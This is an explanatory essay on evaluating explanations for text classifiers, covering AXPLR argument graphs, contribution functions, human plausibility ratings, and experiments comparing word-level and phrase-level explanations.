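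The argument graph therefore adds no information to the weights, as the sceptic says, but AXPLR's defenders are right that the order of presentation matters. Unlike plain grouping, the graph provides a vocabulary for describing how the patterns in a group relate. This can at most make the weights easier to interpret. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni overstate the benefit when they say that the graphs give a more accurate view of how the model used its patterns, because the weights are already accurate. Someone who wants to edit the model also needs the weights themselves.

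### Can we explain the strengths themselves?

Researchers have recently developed methods for explaining an argument's strength in a graph. If one of these methods could show how much each argument really contributes, we might be able to use it to choose a split.

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four ways to measure how much one argument contributes to another:

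- Removal deletes the argument and records how much the other's strength changes.
- Intrinsic removal does the same after first cutting every arrow that leads to the argument, so that the argument gets no credit for its own supporters.
- The Shapley value averages the effect of removal over all the smaller graphs that contain both arguments.
- The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the argument's base score.

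They find that no method has every property one might want. In one of their DF-QuAD examples, one argument affects another through several routes. Removing the first argument raises the second's strength from about 0.37 to 0.5, so the first's contribution should be negative. But slightly raising the first's base score also strengthens the second, so its contribution should be positive. Of the four methods, only removal always agrees with the effect of deleting an argument, only the gradient always agrees with the effect of a small change in base score, and only Shapley values always add up to the total change in strength.

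Their study covers five rules with scores between 0 and 1, but not AXPLR's rule. We can still apply the four definitions to the top-down graph to measure how much "better" contributes to the label "positive". The answer depends on how we treat the arrows from "nothing better" when we remove a word. We can redraw the graph, so that all the phrase's strength goes to whatever remains, or keep the original shares, so that the removed word's share is lost.

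| Method | Graph redrawn | Shares kept at 50% | Shares kept at 80% for "better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic removal | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 1.2 | 0.975 | 0.84 |
| Gradient, per unit of base score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we redraw the graph, the first three methods return the weight of "better", as the flat explanation does. If we keep the shares, removal returns the strength that the split assigned, and the Shapley value also changes with the split. The gradient is 1 for every pattern that favours "positive", so it can't rank "better" against "hot sausages". Scoring an arrow by removing it would only give the arrow from "nothing better" to "better" its share, which is 0.45 under the equal split and 0.72 under the other. Kampik and colleagues take the graph and the strength rule as given, so their methods can't choose the rule.

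The same is true of comparisons between two arguments. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* explains why two arguments differ in strength, with examples from healthcare and bias detection. A reader might use its method to ask why "better" ranks above "hot sausages". Under the equal split, "better" leads by 0.25, and the method could show how much "nothing better" reduced that lead. With 80% going to "better", it trails by 0.02, and the method would explain why it ranks below "hot sausages".

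Counterfactual explanations, which *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* also studies, avoid the problem if they concern only the prediction. Lowering the base score of "better" from 1.2 to 0.9, or that of "hot sausages" from 0.5 to 0.2, brings the classifier's sum to zero. Because these figures are the same in both graphs and for every split, they describe the classifier, but we can't use them to decide which split is better.

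Measuring whole groups of arguments looks more promising. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends contribution functions from single arguments to sets. The set of "nothing better", "nothing" and "better" contributes −0.1 to the classifier's sum in both graphs and for any split, because it contains the phrase and every pattern that shares its weight. This total doesn't determine how to divide the 0.9 within the set, but a reader who sees the total for the whole phrase may not need to know. When two phrases share a pattern, as "nothing better" and "pretty good" share the pattern for a positive word, their sets overlap, and scoring each phrase separately again requires deciding how to divide the shared weight.

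## Do the explanations agree with human judgement?

On clothing reviews, AXPLR's strengths agree with people's judgement better than the classifier's weights do. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this by asking people to rate the patterns and phrases in the explanations. They ran the same test on text messages, but the raters disagreed so much about what counts as a sign of spam that the results are hard to use. Both tests measure plausibility, so a good result doesn't make the graph more faithful.

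### Asking people to rate the evidence

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose 500 test texts from each of the two datasets. They used only texts whose predicted class had a probability above 90%, so that an unsure classifier or an ambiguous text couldn't make an explanation look bad. They left out the hotel reviews because people can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, which makes people's judgements of the evidence unreliable.

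Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then rated the evidence in three forms:

- a pattern, with its translation into plain English
- up to five phrases that the pattern matches in the training texts, such as "was returned" and "be returned"
- the phrase that the pattern matches in the test text, such as "'m better"

The five answers ranged from "definitely positive" (2) to "definitely negative" (−2), with "not sure" scored as 0. For text messages, the two ends were "definitely spam" and "definitely non-spam". Five workers answered each question, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni averaged the five scores.

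They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and the scores in each explanation. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with the scores, and 0 means no linear trend. The scores were signed, so a higher number always meant stronger evidence for "positive" or "spam".

### Results for clothing reviews

| Scores in the explanation | Patterns | Sample phrases | Matched phrases |
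|---|---|---|---|
| Flat explanation | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Top-down, top level, base scores | 0.423 | 0.491 | 0.487 |
| Top-down, top level, strengths | 0.632 | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| Top-down, all levels, strengths | 0.490 | 0.503 | 0.501 |
| Bottom-up, top level, base scores | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.486 |
| Bottom-up, top level, strengths | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.634 |
| Bottom-up, all levels, strengths | 0.610 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

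In both graphs, the top-level strengths match the ratings better than the flat explanation does. For matched phrases, the flat explanation's scores account for 28% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with 47% for the top-down graph and 40% for the bottom-up graph.

Some of this gain could come from the choice of patterns, because AXPLR's top level leaves out many matched patterns and the ones it keeps may be easier to score. We can rule this out by comparing base scores with strengths for the same top-level arguments, so that the patterns and ratings are identical and only the way the scores are calculated differs. Using strengths instead of base scores raises the correlation by about 0.20 in the top-down graph and 0.15 in the bottom-up graph, whichever form of evidence the workers saw. This is the experiment's best evidence that taking related patterns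 into account makes the scores more plausible.

The earlier examples suggest why. "Pretty good" had a weight of −0.7 but a bottom-up strength of +0.5, and most people would presumably call the phrase positive. In the top-down graph, adding up can recombine a weight that training has split between a word and a longer phrase. Suppose "disappointed" and "very disappointed" each have a weight of −0.5, and there is no pattern for "very". In a review that contains the whole phrase, "disappointed" has a signed strength of −1, which better reflects how negative it is.

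Including the lower levels changes little for the bottom-up graph, but it brings the top-down graph back to about 0.50. In a top-down graph, no other patterns affect the most specific ones, so these keep their raw weights, including misleading ones like the −0.7 for "pretty good". In a bottom-up graph, the general patterns keep their raw weights, and a word like "good" usually has a weight with the sign a person would expect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that deep explanations work better with the bottom-up graph.

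The description of the experiment suggests that the flat scores cover every matched pattern. If so, the flat explanation and the two all-level rows cover the same patterns, and bottom-up strengths improve on the weights by about 0.10, while top-down strengths do slightly worse than the weights. The top-down graph would then help only at its top level.

The workers' ratings also matched the scores better when the workers saw phrases instead of a translated pattern. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing a few sample phrases next to each pattern.

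### Why the spam ratings are unreliable

The workers often gave different answers to the same question. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

| Texts | Patterns | Sample phrases | Matched phrases |
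|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.118 |
| Clothing reviews | 0.210 | 0.297 | 0.358 |

If workers used all five answers equally often, two of them would agree by chance 20% of the time. A kappa of 0.358 would then mean that they agreed 49% of the time, and a kappa of 0.001 that they agreed 20%. Fleiss' kappa counts "positive" and "definitely positive" as a full disagreement, so it may understate how closely the clothing raters agreed.

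"Disappointed" and "worthless" are bad signs in almost any review, but "call", "win" and "mobile" appear in both spam and ordinary messages, so a worker who sees only the word has to guess. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had chosen spam because people are good at recognising it, but people normally do so by reading the whole message.

The spam correlations are erratic. For patterns, the correlation is 0.227 for the flat explanation, 0.687 for top-down base scores and only 0.520 for top-down strengths, so adding up the scores to get strengths seems to make the top-level scores less plausible. For matched phrases, on which the workers agreed most, every correlation lies between −0.05 and 0.13. The 0.687 is strange because the ratings behind it agree no better than chance. It is possibly that high because a text message has only about three top-level arguments in the top-down graph, so a few common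 patterns could dominate the result.

Most of the messages were also poorly suited to the test. The filter flagged only 120 of the 1,115 test messages, so it must have let through at least 380 of the 500, and such messages tend to match few patterns.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni base their conclusions on the clothing reviews, which is reasonable given how little the spam raters agreed. However, this means the evidence for AXPLR's plausibility comes from only one classifier and one kind of text.

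### The graph with less context scores slightly higher

The top-down graph was more plausible than the bottom-up graph with all three forms of evidence, scoring 0.03 higher for patterns, 0.07 higher for sample phrases and 0.05 higher for matched phrases. This is surprising, because the bottom-up graph puts specific patterns such as "nothing better" at the top level, which should make it more plausible.

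These differences may be due to chance. The clothing classifier has only 100 patterns, which recur throughout the 500 reviews. If we treat them as 100 independent observations, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.71. The two graphs also have different arguments at the top level, so the workers' ratings aren't directly comparable. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that context at the top level makes an explanation more plausible.

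The study was poorly suited to finding such evidence, because the workers rated fragments outside their texts. In the hot sausages sentence, the top-down graph ranks "better" first as evidence for "positive". A worker who sees only that word would probably agree, not knowing that "nothing" comes before it. Rating fragments out of context can also make phrases harder to judge, since "'m better" is less clear than "better" alone.

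Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, collected judgements in context by asking two electrical engineers and two physicians to highlight the words in online discussion posts that a reader needs to recognise the topic. Researchers can compare any explanation with these highlights. Mohseni and Ragan prefer this to asking people to review finished explanations, which may bias their perception. AXPLR's raters avoided that bias by judging the fragments separately from the explanations' scores, but they judged them without the context. If they had highlighted words in whole reviews instead, they could have marked "nothing better than" as praise.

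### What the correlations leave out

No worker compared a flat explanation with an AXPLR explanation of the same review. The correlation rises when an explanation gives positive scores to positive-sounding fragments across many reviews. It can be high even if the explanation often ranks the wrong reason first, which was the original complaint about the flat explanation.

The 90% threshold also excluded the reviews the classifier was less sure about. A review passes only if the classifier's sum is above 2.2 or below −2.2, so the hot sausages sentence, with a sum of 0.3, would fail. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a survey of methods for evaluating explanations, cites advice to test only predictions that are both confident and correct (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni required only confidence). This separates the quality of the explanation from that of the classifier, but readers have most reason to consult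 an explanation when the evidence conflicts or the label looks wrong.

Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, because a phrase that splits the workers between "definitely positive" and "definitely negative" can get the same average as one that leaves them all unsure. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreement in posts that may contain hate speech. People had highlighted the words that justified their labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.49 for English posts and 0.62 for Portuguese ones.

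How researchers handle this disagreement can change which model looks more plausible. Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a model on the words that most annotators had highlighted and another on graded highlights that preserved the annotators' differences. On the English posts, the graded version scored higher on overlap with the human highlights (0.498 against 0.141), but the majority version scored higher on ranking highlighted words above the others (0.745 against 0.435). Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a test should allow for several valid explanations and take the raters' expertise into account. For example, a doctor may notice flaws in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing.

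High agreement with people is also easy to fake, since an explanation that ignored the classifier and copied the workers' average ratings would have a correlation of 1. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) makes the more basic objection that testing overlap with human highlights penalises a model for any patterns it finds that people don't know about. The paper proposes measuring how well a model can predict the label from the selected words alone. This needs no human raters, but it doesn't measure whether a reader would believe the explanation.

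### Does plausibility predict usefulness?

Plausible explanations matter in practice, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, because a user who finds an explanation senseless may distrust a correct prediction and make the wrong decision. But Schlegel and colleagues point out that a nonsensical explanation can also alert the user to a wrong prediction. Users would lose this warning if explanations always looked sensible. Schlegel and colleagues add that someone may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim on social media.

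*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether ratings of explanations predict their usefulness. Participants saw explanations of a classifier's labels for film reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how well each one showed the system's reasons. They then predicted how the classifier would label an altered version of the review. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings may have been unrelated to usefulness or modestly related to it. LIME received the highest average rating for text, 4.78, but across the study's prediction tests on text it raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of almost 10.

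Later experiments outside text classification found a similar gap. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments. Some received informative explanations, some empty ones that told them nothing new, and some none. People given informative explanations made smaller errors in a later test than those given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied.

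In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions about charts from highlighted regions, and varied how accurate the highlighting was. People's ratings of the explanations correlated at most 0.24 with how well they predicted the decisions. When the highlighting was only 55% correct, they predicted correctly 52.5% of the time, about as often as guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct highlighting, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. Opinions about an explanation may therefore be more informative when it is faithful, but users usually can't check whether it is.

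These studies asked people what they thought of an explanation, while AXPLR's raters judged one fragment at a time, so the results don't transfer directly. But they do make it risky to assume that AXPLR would help anyone just because it correlates better with human ratings.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two studies in which an AI helped people classify texts. Almost all types of explanation added practically nothing to what people could do alone when judging sentiment, but they added more when detecting deceptive texts. A plausibility test needs raters who can already judge the evidence, which is why Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used clothing reviews and left out the hotel reviews. Researchers can therefore often measure plausibility best on the tasks where people least need an explanation.

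## Do people learn more from phrases than from single words?

People tend to learn more about a classifier's decision from phrases than from single words when the same method picks both. But the phrases in these comparisons also contain more text, and a method that shows single words scored best in one of the main tests. AXPLR's plausibility ratings are inconclusive on this question because the raters saw each fragment outside its review. Most of the direct evidence comes from an earlier experiment by AXPLR's creators.

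### Nine methods and three tasks

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) compared nine ways of explaining a convolutional neural network. This kind of network slides small detectors, called filters, along the text. In their network, each filter covered two, three or four words and passed on only its strongest response, and later layers combined the responses into a prediction. The network therefore worked with n-grams (short word sequences), although several of the explanation methods score single words.

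One network was trained to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, and another to sort abstracts from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, into computer science, mathematics and physics. There were six ways of choosing text, and three of them were run in both a word version and a phrase version, making nine methods in total.

| Method | How it chooses text | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
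| Random | By chance | Words or phrases |
| LRP | Passes the network's score for a class back through the layers and divides it among the words | Words or phrases |
| DeepLIFT | Does the same with the difference from the score for a blank text | Words or phrases |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to 5,000 altered copies of the text | Words |
| Grad-CAM-Text | Multiplies each filter's response by its influence on the class | Phrases |
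| Decision trees | Imitates the network's last layers with a tree and reports the n-grams that the tree checks | Phrases |

People then used the explanations for three tasks:

- To reveal a poor model, they looked at a text with highlights from two networks, one of them badly trained, and chose the more reasonable network. Both networks had predicted the same class.
- To test whether an explanation justifies a prediction, they saw only the three strongest fragments from a text and guessed its class. The network had given its prediction a probability above 90%.
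- To investigate an uncertain prediction, they saw the predicted class, its probability, three fragments for it and three against, and guessed the true class. The probability was below 70%, and they never saw the text itself.

A right answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5. In the first two tasks, people could also state no preference, which scored 0. Each task used 100 texts from each collection, and the network had misclassified half of them. For the Amazon reviews, 367 online workers took part, and each question received three answers. For the abstracts, 121 people took part, mostly students of the relevant subjects, and each question received one answer.

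### Guessing the class from three fragments

The second task gives the clearest comparison of words with phrases:

| Method | Amazon, words | Amazon, phrases | arXiv, words | arXiv, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.69 | | 0.70 | |
| Grad-CAM-Text | | 0.65 | | 0.53 |
| Decision trees | | 0.64 | | 0.51 |

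If everyone had answered the Amazon questions confidently, a score of 0.13 would mean 56.5% of the guesses were right, and 0.26 would mean 63%. Phrases did better than words in all six comparisons where both came from the same method. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that anyone who uses LRP or DeepLIFT should show the most relevant words together with their context.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper's significance tests compare each method with the best one for the same texts, so they don't show whether LRP's phrases were significantly better than LRP's words. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two averages over 100 texts would have a standard error of about 0.1. Gains of 0.13 and 0.18 could then be partly luck, and DeepLIFT's gain of 0.02 on Amazon reviews would be too small to distinguish from chance. All six differences have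 the same sign, which is stronger evidence than any single difference.

LIME did best on both collections with single words. It selects words whose removal greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class, and in an accurate network these tend to be words people also associate with the class. LRP and DeepLIFT are less selective in this respect. The choice of words therefore mattered far more than showing their neighbours. LIME had no phrase version, so we don't know whether context would have improved it.

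The scoring also favors LIME, because a guess counted as right if it matched the network's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. LIME scored 0.64 on misclassified reviews, so it was good at making a wrong class look right. That can help a developer understand a mistake, but it may mislead a reader who has to decide whether to trust the label.

### When the neighbours should matter

Context should help most when a word means something different without its neighbours, as with negation. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a film review from which a model picks "life-affirming" as evidence of praise but leaves out the "not" in front of it. A reader who sees only the chosen word can't tell that it was negated.

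Better scores for single words don't solve this problem. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, consider the phrase "not interesting" in a negative review. A method that deletes one word at a time gives "interesting" a negative score, because the review becomes less negative without it. Shapley values divide the phrase's score between the two words, as AXPLR's top-down graph does with "nothing better". Neither set of scores shows that "interesting" is positive and that "not" reverses it. To show this, the explanation needs one score for "interesting" and another for "not interesting".

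Ambiguous words and idioms raise the same difficulty. One Amazon review in the 2019 experiment begins "OK but not what I wanted". LIME lists "wanted" as evidence for a positive review, while Grad-CAM-Text lists "not what I wanted" as evidence against. But Grad-CAM-Text also lists the overlapping phrase "I wanted : These" as evidence for a positive review, so a phrase only helps if it starts and ends in the right place.

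Context should add little when a task depends on keywords. A word such as "theorem" is a strong clue to an abstract's category, whatever words surround it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think that individual keywords are probably enough to sort the arXiv abstracts, whereas many Amazon reviews mention both good and bad points. The sizes of the decision trees that imitated the two networks support this explanation. The trees for Amazon reviews needed more than 5,500 nodes for each class, while those for arXiv needed between 325 and 565.

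LIME's results fit this account. Its words beat the phrases from Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees by 0.17 and 0.19 on arXiv, but by only 0.04 and 0.05 on Amazon reviews, where the differences weren't significant. However, if context were the main benefit of phrases, switching from words to phrases within a method should have helped more on Amazon reviews than on arXiv. It helped less: the gains were 0.13 on Amazon reviews and 0.18 on arXiv for LRP, 0.02 and 0.12 for DeepLIFT, and 0.06 and 0.22 for random selection.

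### More context or simply more text?

Three phrases of two to four words each contain six to twelve words in total, so they show more of the text than three single words do. If the answer depends on keywords, each extra word is another chance to show one. That would explain why phrases helped more on arXiv, though technical terms such as "Wasserstein distance" also make more sense whole, and the students who judged the abstracts could recognise them.

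Random phrases scored 0.29 on arXiv, slightly more than the words chosen by LRP and DeepLIFT, which scored 0.26. Switching from words to phrases also raised the score more for random selection than for either method, so on these abstracts people would have benefited from longer fragments whether or not the network had used them.

The way LRP chooses phrases probably widened the gap in length. A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, so adding a word with a positive score always raises the phrase's score, up to the limit of four. In the Amazon example above, LRP's three phrases are "are hard, not", "about 6" between" and "not what I wanted". Each has four items, counting punctuation, so the reader gets twelve items instead of three.

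An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying them independently:

| Amount of text | Separate words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | The three strongest words | The strongest three-word phrase |
| Nine words | The nine strongest words | The three strongest three-word phrases |

Differences between the columns would measure the benefit of context, and differences between the rows would measure the benefit of more text. The 2019 experiment compared conditions close to the top-left and bottom-right cells. A fifth group could see the nine words of the three phrases in shuffled order. Since this group would see the same words as the group with intact phrases, any difference between them would come from the order and closeness of the words. The test should include a keyword task and a task with a lot of negation, because context should matter much more in the negation task.

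*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) comes close to comparing phrases with single words. Its system, FRESH, uses one model to score the words of a text, then extracts either the highest-scoring run of k words or the k highest-scoring words wherever they occur. A separate classifier is trained on the extracts alone. In a small study, people guessed the label from only the extract. The texts were film reviews and reading-comprehension passages. For the passages, the label was whether a proposed answer to a question was correct.

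| Texts | Choice of extract | Accuracy with one run | Accuracy with scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random | 84% | 65% |
| Film reviews | An earlier extraction method | 88% | 84% |
| Film reviews | FRESH | 92% | 87% |
| Passages | Random | 65% | 58% |
| Passages | An earlier extraction method | 57% | 66% |
| Passages | FRESH | 69% | 65% |

An unbroken run of words was better than the same amount of scattered words in five of the six comparisons. The difference was largest for randomly chosen text from film reviews, at 19 percentage points. When a method chose the words, the run was only 4 or 5 points better on the reviews. Context seems to matter less when the words are informative, which is consistent with LIME's success. In the other comparison, scattered words were 9 points better. A single run can miss the relevant sentence, while scattered words may include something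 from every part of the passage.

These extracts are much longer than AXPLR's phrases, however. FRESH kept about 30% of a film review, and the reviews average 728 words, so a continuous extract contains around 220 words, or several whole sentences. Readers can recognise a complaint from that much text, so the results provide little evidence about whether two or three adjacent words help more than the same number of separate ones.

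*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison using a classifier instead of human readers. The classifier labeled sentences from film reviews after seeing at most a fifth of each one, or about four words. For four ways of choosing the words, accuracy was 71%, 60%, 70% and 81% with adjacent words, and 74%, 59%, 68% and 81% with separate words. Both sets average 70.5%, so adjacent words were no more useful to the classifier than separate ones. If people do better with short phrases, it may be because phrases are easier for them to read.

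Shen and colleagues tested the other design choice, how much text to show. They built a model that can extract any chosen percentage of a film review, with a preference for continuous phrases, and used it on 100 reviews. Because people do better when they see more text, they also prepared random extracts of the same length, again with some continuity. They asked 110 workers to guess whether each review was positive or negative, and no worker saw the same review twice.

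When people saw selected extracts that made up 10% of the text, they guessed the model's label correctly 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random extracts. As the extracts grew from 10% to 40% of the text, the F1 score on negative reviews rose from 0.61 to 0.80 for selected extracts and from 0.62 to 0.70 for random ones. The F1 score combines how many of the negative reviews people found with how often they were right when they guessed "negative". Longer extracts helped even when they were chosen at random, but selected extracts did better than random ones only once they were long enough. Showing people more than about 40% of a review helped little.

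Part of the advantage of phrases in the 2019 experiment therefore probably came from their length. We can't tell from this how much, because going from three words to nine isn't comparable to going from 70 to 290.

### Uncertain predictions and awkward fragments

In the third task of the 2019 experiment, where the network's confidence was low, extra text on its own did not help. The scores below are given separately for texts the network classified correctly and incorrectly.

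| Method | Amazon, correct | Amazon, incorrect | arXiv, correct | arXiv, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Random phrases | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LIME (words) | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| LRP words | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP phrases | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT words | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT phrases | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

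People mostly followed the network's predictions. Someone who always does this gains as much on the correct predictions as they lose on the incorrect ones, and for most methods the average score over all texts was close to zero. On Amazon reviews, even the best method, decision trees, scored 0.10, which was not significantly better than random words.

Phrases did better than single words in all eight comparisons for LRP and DeepLIFT, while random phrases did better than random words in only two of four. This suggests that the phrases helped because a method had chosen them, not just because they were longer. But people also saw the predicted class and its probability, which may have masked any effect of a few random fragments. Nine separate words chosen by LRP might also have helped as much as its three phrases.

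The largest gain came from LRP on arXiv, where its phrases averaged 0.17 and its words −0.06. One abstract shows how this could happen. The network gave physics a probability of 48% and computer science, the correct answer, only 7%. LRP picked "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics. (A multi-armed bandit is a problem about learning which of several options gives the highest reward.) Anyone who knows the field would recognize these phrases as machine learning, and a participant confidently chose computer science. The words "settings", "distance" and "gradients" could each have come from any of the three subjects.

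LIME no longer performed best in this task. It finds good evidence both for and against a class, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suspect that people could not decide between two convincing lists of words without context.

Phrases brought no clear benefit in the first task, which asked people to spot the poorer network. On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than any other, including the random ones, and people's answers agreed little more than chance. On arXiv, LRP scored higher with phrases (0.12) than with words (−0.03), but DeepLIFT scored about the same with both (0.06 and 0.07). People also tended to prefer the network with more highlighted fragments when the fragments were of similar quality. This is another reason to control the amount of text, since a longer explanation can look more reasonable without being more informative.

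Some participants rated explanations lower because the fragments crossed sentence boundaries. One ran from the end of a sentence about a greedy algorithm into the words "In this paper". Each filter covers a fixed number of words regardless of grammar, so an n-gram can easily join unrelated pieces. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend accounting for syntax in real applications. AXPLR has a similar problem with fragments such as "My I".

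### Words highlighted inside a text

People in the class-guessing task saw fragments without the surrounding text. Many tools instead colour the important words in the full text, which lets readers see the context, though they may also misread the colours.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people about highlights in 150 Wikipedia sentences. The participants believed that a model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact, and that darker words had mattered more to its decision. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sentence about a company headquartered in New York, for example, they might rate "York".

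In the first experiment, with 64 participants and random shades, people's ratings of a word's importance depended on the shades of neighbouring words, although only the word's own shade was meant to matter. A darker shade on the word to the left raised the rating of a moderately shaded word if both belonged to the same phrase, as "New" and "York" do. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. People apparently treat "New York" as one unit and spread the importance over it, but compare unrelated words with each other.

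The second experiment used real Shapley-based scores and 36 participants. Neighbouring words again had an effect, but within phrases it now came from the word to the right. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the real scores of neighbouring words depend on each other.

The effects are small. In the first experiment, the word's own shade had a test statistic of 581, while no neighbour effect had one above 1.5, and two of the three significant neighbour effects had p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a "proof of existence" for one common setting, but they question whether word-level highlights are the right way to communicate such scores. An explanation that gives "New York" a single score would avoid neighbour effects between its two words. The study didn't test such a display, so we don't know whether people would read it more accurately.

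### Phrase explanations that people rated

Several studies have found that people like explanations made of phrases, but each changed more than the length of the fragments.

Jin and colleagues arranged a sentence as a tree, with single words at the bottom and longer and longer phrases above them, and coloured every part by its score. Their scoring method, sampling and occlusion, replaces the words around a phrase with plausible alternatives many times and averages how much the prediction changes when the phrase is blanked out. The score therefore depends less on the particular sentence. People then ranked four coloured trees for the same prediction by how much each would make them trust the model.

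On sentences from film reviews, sampling and occlusion ranked significantly above a method that adds up the scores of the words in a phrase. Its scores also correlated somewhat better with people's ratings of how positive each phrase was (0.66 against 0.60). But no group saw words alone, so the study supports giving phrases their own scores when an explanation includes phrases, but doesn't show whether including them helps. It also measured trust rather than learning.

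Rajagopal and colleagues did compare their system, SelfExplain, with a word-level display. SelfExplain adds two layers to a classifier. One scores the grammatical phrases in the input, and the other retrieves phrases from the training texts that influenced the prediction. For 50 film-review sentences, fourteen computer science students compared SelfExplain's explanations with two alternatives, highlighted words and influential training examples. SelfExplain showed a 32% gain in how often the students found an explanation adequate and a 29% gain in how often they found it the most understandable. It also received the highest trust ratings.

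The explanations the students saw combined phrases, a different scoring method and extra material from the training texts, so any of these could explain the preference. In a smaller test, three judges predicted the model's decisions on 16 sentences, and their accuracy improved by 22% on average when they had SelfExplain's explanations. This test comes closer to measuring what people learn, but it compared SelfExplain's explanations only with no explanation, so the judges might have improved as much with highlighted words.

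In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) score words and phrases with the same classifier, which applies logistic regression to the numbers a language model uses to represent a sentence. To score a word, they delete it from the sentence and measure how much the sentence's distance from the boundary between the classes changes. To score a phrase, they do the same with a whole grammatical unit, so that the remaining text is still grammatical.

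The two researchers marked the positive and negative parts of 30 sentences of financial news and compared their marks with the classifier's scores. For the first annotator, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. On its face, the classifier's scores match the annotator's marks about twice as well for phrases as for words.

This figure calls for caution, partly because the only two annotators had also built the system. They found the phrases hard to label, because deleting a long unit can leave a sentence that makes no sense or no longer concerns the original topic. Most words in a sentence carry no sentiment, so small random differences in their scores affect the ranking. Buckmann and Hill saw this scatter shrink when they deleted whole phrases, so the higher correlation may mean that deleting a phrase gives a less noisy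 measurement. However, phrase scores varied about 30% more between classifiers trained on different samples. Like AXPLR's ratings, the comparison measures only plausibility.

### When a phrase is too short

Sometimes the words that matter together are too far apart to fit in a phrase of reasonable length. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both. Highlighting the name and the words around it wouldn't show this connection, so some methods score pairs of words or passages that are far apart.

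Recent research, including studies with human participants, has largely moved from highlights to explanations in full sentences. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared highlighted words with written explanations for detecting fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. The interviewees mentioned contradictions, excessive detail, a promotional tone and a lack of balance between good and bad points. They hardly ever relied on particular words, and genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary.

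Naveed and colleagues included these cues in the instructions for a language model, which wrote the explanations. In one toy review, the customer describes buying the toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and then as a birthday present for a son. The written explanation includes both purchases, while the highlighted version colours separate words. Even a phrase display would make this pattern hard to see, because the two presents appear in different sentences and neither is suspicious by itself.

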